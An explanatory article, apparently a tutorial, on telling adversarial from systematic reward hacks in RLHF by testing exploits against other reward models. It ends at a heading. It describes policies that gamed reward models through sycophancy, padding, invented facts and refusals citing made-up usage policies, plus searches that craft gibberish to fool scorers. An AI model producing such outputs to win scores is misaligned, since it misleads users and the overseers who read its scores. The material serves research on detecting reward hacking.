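# How to tell adversarial from systematic reward hacks by experiment

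## Reward models and the two ways their scores go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the response. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made the first ChatGPT possible and is still one stage in training modern chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the technique into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being adjusted in the last step is called the policy, and the same model before the adjustment is called the reference policy. Newer training methods check answers in mathematics or code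 with a program, so they don't need a reward model for those tasks. Tone, format and general helpfulness are much harder to check with a program, so developers still use reward models to score them.

A reward model's score can be wrong, and training a policy to score highly tends to push it towards outputs whose scores are too high. An exploit is a feature or pattern of output that raises the score without a matching rise in quality. Some exploits depend on a quirk of one trained network, while others depend on a bias shared by many networks and sometimes by the human raters. The two kinds need different remedies, but they can be hard to tell apart from the text alone.

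### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks one. Write y⁺ for the response the rater chose and y⁻ for the other. To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

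Here r is the reward model. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the two responses score the same, the formula gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order. Lambert describes the usual network as an ordinary language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score.

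The loss contains only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt would therefore fit the data equally well. Every test that compares reward models has to put their scores on a common scale first, because a raw score of 3 from one model can't be compared directly with a 1 from another. The loss also covers only the responses that raters saw, so the network's score for text unlike any of them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

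### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. For each prompt, the developer samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy further. A larger n means harder optimisation, because the chosen response comes from further out in the tail of the scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Since this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, developers subtract a penalty for drift, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the responses that the policy now writes, work out for each how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average.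 The result is zero when the two models write alike, and it grows as the policy comes to favour text that the reference policy would seldom produce. The objective is then to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where λ sets how much drift costs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known exact solution of this problem: the ideal policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by e^(r/λ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but it cannot drift far. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256.

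A reward model can be quite accurate and still fail when a policy is optimised against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible outputs. The reference policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, and it happens to rank the third output first. This error would go unnoticed in ordinary samples, because the reward correctly ranks the best output above the middling one and the worst rarely appears. Multiplying the probabilities by e^(r/λ) with a small enough λ, however, makes the worst output the most likely. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the general point that a reward model can be right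 on average over the comparisons it was fitted to, while optimisation concentrates on the region where its error is large and positive.

### Over-optimisation

The standard picture of what happens next comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality at every stage of optimisation would have taken a great many human labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. A stand-in of this kind is called a gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

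"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al.) reports that as optimisation against a proxy reward model increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. The stage at which the two scores diverge is called over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

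The fall in the gold score matters more than its flattening. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy score. A fall requires another kind of error, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to text moving outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

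More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using small open models and an ordinary KL penalty. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, but between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by gold reward. This is compatible with the 2022 results. Most of those runs had no KL penalty, and where Gao and colleagues did add one, it acted like stopping training early. A policy under a moderate penalty may never reach the point where gold reward starts to fall.

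However, neither design can detect errors in the gold reward. The gold reward is itself a reward model and supplies the labels, so whatever it gets wrong counts as right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They give the example of a simulated robotic hand which, under human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The reward model may have predicted the raters correctly, because the raters themselves were fooled. So when training on human feedback goes wrong through the reward, either the raters rewarded the wrong thing or the reward model failed to predict the raters, and an experiment with a synthetic gold reward can only show the second.

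### Three parts of a score

Whether the raters or the network erred is one question. Whether other networks make the same error is another, and the answers do not line up neatly. It helps to write the score of reward model i as a sum:

rᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x, y) + uᵢ(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the response, c is an error common to all the reward models under consideration, and uᵢ is an error specific to model i. The decomposition follows Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, who also allow each model an offset for each prompt. The offset drops out when one compares responses to the same prompt, and that is the comparison an exploit calls for. Swap an ordinary response for an exploiting one, and the score changes by

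Δrᵢ = Δq + Δc + Δuᵢ

By definition, an exploit has a large Δrᵢ without a large Δq. It is adversarial if the gain comes from Δuᵢ and systematic if it comes from Δc. The word "adversarial" comes from research on inputs that fool image classifiers and doesn't imply that the policy intends to exploit anything. If another reward model j scores the same two responses, Δrᵢ − Δrⱼ equals Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ, because quality and common error cancel. An adversarial exploit should therefore raise model i's score but have little effect on model j's, while a systematic one should raise both. An exploit found against one reward model transfers if it also raises the score from another.

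If the parts are independent, the mean score of J models has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding models reduces only the second term. Disagreement among the models, which people often use as a warning sign, depends only on u, so the models can agree closely and still all be wrong.

The scores from a panel of reward models cannot by themselves separate true quality from an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding some function h to the true quality and subtracting h from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores would therefore be the same whether lists are good or every reward model overrates them. Telling these cases apart requires an anchor outside the panel, such as human judgement or an answer that a program can check. The anchor also has to be good, because noise in a single anchor looks just like an error that all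 the models share. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models as anchors, the two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which gives little reason to treat either as a measure of true quality.

The common error c is the sum of rater bias b and shared extrapolation error s. Rater bias arises when raters' tastes depart from quality q and the reward models learn those tastes from the raters' labels. Shared extrapolation error arises when networks trained on similar data extend a pattern in that data beyond the point where people would still agree with it. A panel of reward models estimates q + b + s, and a panel of people like the original raters estimates q + b, so the difference between the two estimates is s. Separating b from q requires a better judge than the original raters, such as an expert with time to check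 the facts.

### An example of each

Adversarial exploits tend to look odd. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Because the policy was rewarded for disagreement between the models, the search selected for errors that the two models did not share. The experiment shows that good reward models have model-specific errors that are easy to find with a deliberate search, but it does not measure how often ordinary training finds them.

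Length is the plainest example of shared extrapolation error. Gao and colleagues imagine training comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. A network fitted to them would score longer answers higher without limit, and so would most other networks fitted to the same comparisons. The raters never saw a ten-page reply to a yes-or-no question, so they never endorsed one. Gao and colleagues had observed policies that wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. Eisenstein and colleagues print a real output of this general type, a wordy reply that never answers the question but that every reward model in their group rated as good. Next to it they print an off-topic reply that only an individual model overrated.

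The best-studied example of rater bias is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false beliefs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer to an accurate correction. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the agreeable answer an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. A million more comparisons from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce the advantage. Optimisation makes the bias worse. With λ = 0.1, a policy that started out writing the two answers equally often ends up writing the agreeable one about 58 times as often as the correction. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues analyse the same mechanism. They work with the preferences of the whole population of raters, not a finite sample, so the bias they describe is not caused by too little data.

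Real exploits can mix the components. Wang and colleagues trained two proxies, one from the Qwen family of open models and one from the Llama family, on comparisons drawn from the same pool, and matched them at 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Neither could tell true statements from false ones, but policies exploited this shared weakness differently depending on the proxy. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented particulars about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of trials. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering, leaving 67% to 98% of plain factual questions open, typically with advice on how to look the answer up. An error may also run through one model family and be absent from the next, so "common to all models" is always relative to some set of models.

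### Why the cause matters

A developer who finds an exploit will usually consider collecting more labels or adding a second reward model, but each remedy works on only some causes. Fresh labels on the exploiting responses should correct an error specific to one reward model. They should also correct a shared extrapolation error, because raters now see the extreme text for themselves. They cannot remove rater bias if the same raters supply them. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that the learned reward can fully absorb a bias common to all annotators, because that bias is a function of the prompt and the response. One annotator's deviation from the rest, however, depends on who is judging, which the policy never observes. Checking that raters agree does not rule out shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction,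 in which case their agreement partly reflects the bias. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Remaining rater bias could explain these diminishing returns, but so could many other things.

A second network may catch an error specific to the first, but not one that both share. It is an easy safeguard against missing punctuation but almost useless against flattery.

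You often can't tell from an exploit's description which kind of error caused it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model gave high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. The raters may have favoured politeness, any network trained on their comparisons might have overrated apologies, or this network alone might have done so. Scoring the apologies with other reward models would distinguish the last possibility from the first two, and asking people would distinguish the first two from each other, so both tests are needed.

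The table lists what each test should show if the definitions above are right. These are predictions to be checked against experiments. A matched pair is two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

| Test | Adversarial exploit | Systematic: shared extrapolation error | Systematic: rater bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the exploit with other reward models | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains | The gain remains |
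| Ask people to compare it with an ordinary response | They reject it | They reject it | Raters like the original ones prefer it; careful experts may not |
| Measure how probable the text is under the reference policy | Very improbable | Ordinary wording, unusual in degree | Fairly ordinary |
| Test many reward models on matched pairs for style | No common direction | Common direction, strongest at extremes | Common direction, and people lean the same way |
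| Retrain on the same labels with a new random seed | This exploit goes, another may appear | It stays | It stays |
| Retrain with the same raters' labels on the exploiting text | It goes | It shrinks or goes | It stays |

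## Scoring the exploit with other reward models

When a different reward model scores an exploit, the exploit should lose most of its advantage if it depends on one network's error, and keep it if it depends on a bias the networks share. This is a natural first test because it needs no human labels and many reward models are free to download. The result is easy to misread, though, because two reward models' scores differ somewhat even on ordinary text, and both may score an optimised response highly because it really is better.

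### The procedure

The test involves a target reward model, one or more comparison models and a set of prompts.

1. Sample ordinary responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Optimise against the target alone, by best-of-n, reinforcement learning or a deliberate search for errors, and collect the optimised responses to the same prompts.
3. Score both sets of responses with the target and with each comparison model.
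4. Convert the scores to a common scale.
5. Compare the gain on the target with the gain on the comparison models.

Step 4 has to deal with two differences between reward models. Each has its own zero point, which can shift from prompt to prompt, and some spread their scores more widely than others. Subtracting the score of an ordinary response to the same prompt takes care of the zero point. Dividing by the standard deviation of the model's scores on ordinary responses takes care of the spread. For reward model j the normalised gain is then

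Gⱼ = average over prompts of [rⱼ(x, optimised) − rⱼ(x, ordinary)] / sⱼ

where sⱼ is that standard deviation. If i is the target, Gⱼ / Gᵢ is the share of the gain that transfers. Suppose an exploit adds 6 points on a target whose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.3 points on a comparison model with a standard deviation of 0.5. The normalised gains are 3 and 0.6, so 20% of the gain transfers, although the raw scores would suggest 5%. The share is negative if the comparison model scores the exploit below ordinary text.

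Even without an exploit, the share rarely reaches 100%. Keeping the response that the target scores highest favours responses that the target happens to overrate, and another model will usually score those a little lower. The size of the gap depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' scores across ordinary responses to the same prompt. If the scores are roughly normal, selecting on the target raises the comparison model's normalised score by ρ times as much as the target's, for any n. If ρ = 0.8, a share of 80% is therefore expected without an exploit, but a share of 10% would be a sign of one. It makes sense to measure ρ first, using the ordinary responses from step 1.

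### The precedent in image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same question some years earlier. An adversarial example in that field is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier now assigns it to the wrong class. Such alterations often fool other classifiers too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed an explanation. Classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including ones too faint for people to see. Some of these patterns are "non-robust", meaning that a tiny alteration can reverse their relation to the label. Two classifiers trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust patterns, so an alteration that exploits them works on both.

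To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard classifier assigned it to a wrong class. They then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A fresh classifier trained on it got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule paired each true class with a wrong one. Guessing would have scored 10%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried patterns that predict the class of real photographs. The researchers also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned more from these images were fooled more often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

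Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by building adversarial images that do not transfer. His search minimised the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, wrong class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

Here f is the target, and the fᵢ are ten other classifiers of the same design, each trained from a different random start. The alteration had to fool the target while leaving the other ten correct. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained classifier that was not used in the search. Images from a standard attack fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new classifier 52.1% of the time. His images fooled the target 98.6% of the time but the new classifier only 0.8% of the time. A fresh classifier trained on his images also learned almost nothing about real photographs. It got 2.5% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% after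 training on images from the standard attack.

In a response published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are plain bugs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their trend, since those images don't transfer and contain nothing to learn. The two sides mostly agree that the same network has errors of both kinds and that the search method largely determines which kind turns up. That literature calls both kinds "adversarial", but the images that transfer correspond to systematic exploits, and only Nakkiran's correspond to adversarial ones.

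The comparison goes only so far. An attacker on images must keep the alteration tiny, whereas a policy can rewrite the whole response.

### Twenty-five reward models trained on the same preferences

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimised a policy against one and scored the result with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this gap may understate the problem, because the base models of both reward models shared the same pretraining data. In their own experiment, they trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in a random seed, which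 set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries and 69.2% on the assistant task, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they picked different ones for 55% to 61% of prompts. Models that shared a pretraining seed picked different ones for 30% to 45%.

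Comparing scores is more informative than checking whether the models pick the same winner, because the top few responses may be almost equally good. The table gives the gain in the target's score over a single random response, and the share of that gain that remained when the other models scored the same winners. All the models here have 3 billion parameters.

| Task | n | Gain on the target | Share kept, same pretraining seed | Share kept, different pretraining seed |
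|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 2 | 0.64 | 90% | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | 16 | 1.78 | 89% | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | 64 | 2.21 | 89% | 76% |
| Assistant | 2 | 0.55 | 90% | 82% |
| Assistant | 16 | 1.51 | 89% | 81% |
| Assistant | 32 | 1.71 | 89% | 81% |

The absolute gap between the target and the other models widens as n grows. Eisenstein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are underspecified, meaning that the training data don't determine how they behave on unfamiliar text. But the share hardly changes, as one would expect from two models whose scores correlate at about 0.8, even without a special exploit. At these values of n, best-of-n seems to have picked up little beyond ordinary disagreement between reward models.

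Reinforcement learning did more damage. The researchers measured it by scoring the trained policies' outputs with a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models as targets, weakening the KL penalty from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.025 lowered the score from 1.43 to −0.35. At the weaker penalty, policies trained against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds scored 1.22, while those trained against the average of five that shared a pretraining seed scored only 0.04. Averaging removes only errors that the models do not share, so much of the damage must have come from errors specific to one pretraining run. The largest reward models were far less fragile. With them as targets, weakening the penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the score only from 2.32 to 2.25.

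### Exploits that averaging did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked by hand for ways the trained policies had drifted far from both the reference policy and the preference data. They found five, and averaging several reward models prevented none of them. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly half of the policy's outputs under three of the five individual reward models and under their average. Under the averaged reward, the Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. The news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, whichever reward model was the target.

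This design differs slightly from the five steps above. Besides rescoring one policy's outputs, the researchers trained a separate policy against each reward model and checked whether the policies learned the same behavior. If they did, that is good evidence of a shared bias strong enough to steer training. Different behavior is weaker evidence against a shared bias, since the two policies in Wang and colleagues' experiment behaved quite differently even though their reward models shared the same weakness.

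All five exploits count as systematic, but they probably have different origins. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and the reward models seem to have extended that preference well past the range that raters saw. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about as common among the rejected responses as among the preferred ones. Raters may still have preferred lists for certain kinds of question, which an overall count would hide. On the news task, the reward models were trained to judge whether a summary follows from its source, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the source. These models may well have been right about factual consistency, in which case the fault lay in rewarding nothing else. Rescoring with more reward models cannot separate these explanations, because they would all give much the same scores.

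### Searching for disagreement

The deliberate search by Bukharin and colleagues, which they call Adv-RM, starts from the other end, with disagreement between two reward models. It first rescales both models to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Write R₁ for the target, R₂ for the second model and w for a weight. The policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − w·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

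where T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and C is large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. The policy therefore has to keep the target's score above average while driving the second model's score down. The researchers tried weights of 8, 10 and 12. Afterwards they kept only responses on which the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level. Both parts of the reward turned out to be essential. In a controlled trial the method succeeded 93% of the time, but only 16% of the time with equal weights, and never without the threshold.

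In that trial, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, and a larger reward model served as the gold reward. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the response above average while the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Every attack succeeded on held-out prompts. By comparison, only 1.3% of outputs met the same standard when a policy was trained in the ordinary way for three times the optimal number of steps. Changing the order of the data is about the smallest difference two reward models can have, yet the two models still had different errors.

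The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. To check the results, they showed pairs of responses to four people who did not know which method had produced them, with 50 samples per method. An attack counted as a success if people preferred the response that the attacked reward model had scored lower. The researchers also had language models, including Llama 405B, judge pairs.

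| Target | Second model used in the search | Weakness found | Attacks confirmed by people | Attacks confirmed by Llama 405B | Ordinary over-optimisation, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | An in-house model | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 82% | 18% |

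Each target had its own weakness, as expected of adversarial exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues scored the attacks on each target with the other targets, they found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

Llama 405B was a poor substitute for people on one target, Llama-Nemotron 70B. It confirmed 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83% and another judge, DeepSeek-R1, confirmed 71%. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that this attack mostly failed. A language-model judge's preference counted only if the judge repeated it with the two responses in the opposite order. This strict rule may have lowered its figures, but it also applied to the other two targets, where Llama 405B came close to the human figures. The researchers suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges as well. Llama 405B and this target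 both belong to the Llama family, so a shared weakness is plausible, although the experiment wasn't designed to test for one.

The last column shows that people confirmed only about one in five of the over-optimised responses as worse than the alternative. In the controlled trial, Bukharin and colleagues noticed that an over-optimised policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as heavy formatting. Ordinary over-optimisation seldom produced anything like gibberish, at least at this length of training.

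### What a search for disagreement cannot show

The weak transfer in this experiment is partly a product of the search. Replacing each score with its three parts, true quality q, common error c and model-specific error u, gives

R₁ − w·R₂ = (1 − w)(q + c) + u₁ − w·u₂

With w = 10, the factor in front of q + c is −9, so the policy gets more reward for responses that are bad (low q) and that reward models in general do not overrate (low c). If all reward models overrate long answers, a longer answer raises c and lowers the policy's reward by nine times that increase, which steers the search away from systematic exploits. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly.

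The last term also rewards the policy for responses that the second model underrates, and some of those might be good, so the human check was needed. In that check, the second model was right every time for the Skywork target and about four times in five for the other two.

A successful attack therefore fails to transfer to the second model by construction, and reporting that failure as a finding would be circular. Only models that took no part in the search can provide evidence. The three targets allow six comparisons, each scoring the attacks on one target with another. Two of these use Llama-Nemotron 70B to score attacks it helped to select, so they provide no evidence, but the other four do. For example, the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B did not transfer to Nemotron 340B, which had played no part in finding them. A cleaner design would reserve some reward models for scoring and use them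 neither to guide the search nor to filter its results.

Scoring an exploit with other models can show that it is adversarial, but not that most exploits are. Nakkiran's images failed to fool a classifier outside the search because the search had penalised images that fooled ten similar classifiers. A standard attack on the same target produced images that transferred about half the time. Measuring what proportion of exploits in ordinary training are adversarial would require running the transfer test on outputs from that training.

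### Searches that use only the target's score

One way to avoid this bias is to leave the second model out. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a policy only on the target's score, with no KL penalty. To get away from readable text, they replaced each token (a word or piece of a word) in the policy's output with another, using a fixed substitution, before the target scored it. They attacked two reward models from the same series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and compared the gibberish with GPT-5's answers.

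With a random substitution, all 800 outputs beat the GPT-5 answer on the Llama-based model, by an average score of 43.8 to 17.5. On the Qwen-based model, 93% did. Random strings of tokens scored below zero on both models, so neither rewards just any nonsense, and the search had to find particular patterns. In another version of the attack on the Llama-based model, the winning text's high score depended on its ending. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, well below the GPT-5 answers, and adding the last 256 raised the score above 30.

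Two reward models can have the same vulnerability without sharing an exploit. The winning patterns looked different on the two models, which together with the fragility suggests model-specific errors. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how either model scored the gibberish found against the other. That would be a simple experiment, and its result would avoid the selection effect in Adv-RM because no second model guided the search. Until someone runs it, calling these exploits adversarial is a reasonable guess.

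An exploit can also transfer only between models trained on the same dataset. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy so that, for certain prompts, its good responses tended to mention the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the responses by quality. In 41% of the resulting comparisons the winner mentioned AI and the loser did not, and the reverse happened in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these comparisons was then tested on new pairs of responses with similar content, only one of which contained the word. It scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. A second model, trained on the same data without a separate reward model, showed the same bias in 74.4%. GPT-4.1 preferred the response without the word in 79.4% of similar pairs, so the bias came from the way the policy's responses had skewed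 the data. Someone who compared only two models trained on that data would find that both favor the word, and would call the exploit systematic without noticing that it came from a single dataset.

The same experiment exposes a flaw in the five-step procedure. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n with other reward models that had no bias towards the word "AI". The proportion of responses mentioning AI still rose with n, because this policy's better answers tended to contain the word. A developer who optimised against the tainted reward model and rescored the outputs with an outside one could easily see a gain on both and wrongly conclude that the exploit transfers, when the outside model was rewarding quality. The remedy is to rescore matched pairs as well, each consisting of an optimised response and a copy with the suspected feature removed and as little else as possible changed. If the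 outside model doesn't score the copy lower, the feature itself has not transferred, even if optimisation raised the score of the whole response.

The most striking case of transfer so far comes from language models used as judges, which read a response and grade it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as its gold judge, grading responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies against each kind.

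Policies trained against the judges that did not reason showed the usual over-optimisation. Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept scoring higher with both the training judge and the gold judge. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy made up to fit it, and to add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated such responses highly even though its instructions included a rule meant to guard against outputs written to win high scores.

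The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. The shared error is therefore probably not just a result of the small judges learning from the gold judge's grades and reasoning, although Liu and colleagues found that access to this reasoning was essential for training the reasoning judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, a policy built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Few people who asked for a story would be happy with a made-up usage policy, so the judges' preference for it is more likely a shared extrapolation error than a taste they picked up from human raters. A developer who took the gold judge's rising scores as proof of better writing would have been wrong, and checking with GPT-4.1 would not have revealed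 the mistake.

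## How independent the comparison models are

An exploit may work on a second reward model because of a bias common to most reward models, or only because the two models share something, such as a base model or a set of training comparisons. A transfer result therefore means little until we know how the comparison model differs from the target.

### What a comparison model still shares

The table runs from the closest comparison models to the most distant. Each row adds a difference and keeps the differences above it.

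| New difference from the target | What the two models still share | What transfer would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Base model, comparisons, raters | An accident of one fine-tuning run |
| Data split | Base model, source of the responses, raters | An accident of which comparisons the target saw |
| Pretraining seed | Network design, pretraining text, source of the responses, raters | An accident of one pretraining run |
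| Model family | Source of the responses, raters, much public web text | A peculiarity of one developer's base models |
| Preference dataset | Often the raters or their instructions, much public web text | A pattern in one collection of comparisons |
| Rater pool | Tastes that most people hold, much public web text | The tastes of one group of raters |

Transfer is most informative between models that differ in both their pretraining and the comparisons they were trained on. Suppose two fine-tuning seeds of the same Llama model both overrate responses that open with a compliment. The cause could be Llama's pretraining, the comparisons both were trained on, or the raters who made them. If a Qwen model trained on comparisons from different raters also overrates these responses, far fewer explanations remain.

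When an exploit fails to transfer, a close comparison model narrows down the cause better than a distant one. If the exploit works on one seed and not on another, the error must come from a single training run, because nothing else differs. If it works on the Llama model and not on the distant Qwen model, the error could come from the run, the base model, the comparisons or the raters. A good test needs both close and distant comparison models.

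The order of the rows is only a rough guide. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging over pretraining seeds protected policies against reward hacking better than averaging over fine-tuning seeds did, which fits this order. Measurements of model families and datasets fit it less well.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Take J reward models whose errors each have a variance of 1, and let ρₑ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The common error then has variance ρₑ and each model-specific error has variance 1 − ρₑ, so the average of the scores has an error variance of

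ρₑ + (1 − ρₑ) / J

Five models with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2. If ρₑ = 0.6, five models reduce it only to 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Dividing 1 by the variance gives the number of independent models that would give the same variance, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρₑ), which never exceeds 1/ρₑ.

| Error correlation ρₑ | Error variance, 5 models | Error variance, 20 models | Lowest possible | 5 models are worth | Expected disagreement |
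|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The last column is the expected variance of the models' scores around their own average, which is 1 − ρₑ. In the table, the scores differ least where their average is least reliable. We can calculate ρₑ from this disagreement only because the table fixes the total error variance at 1. In practice nobody knows the total, and disagreement measures only the model-specific part.

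The correlation between two models' scores does not determine ρₑ either, because good responses raise both scores. If true quality has variance V and is unrelated to the errors, the scores correlate at (V + ρₑ)/(V + 1). A score correlation of 0.8 could come from V = 4 with independent errors or from V = 1 with ρₑ = 0.6. Estimating ρₑ requires responses whose quality is known from another source.

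### What a search can gain from the shared part

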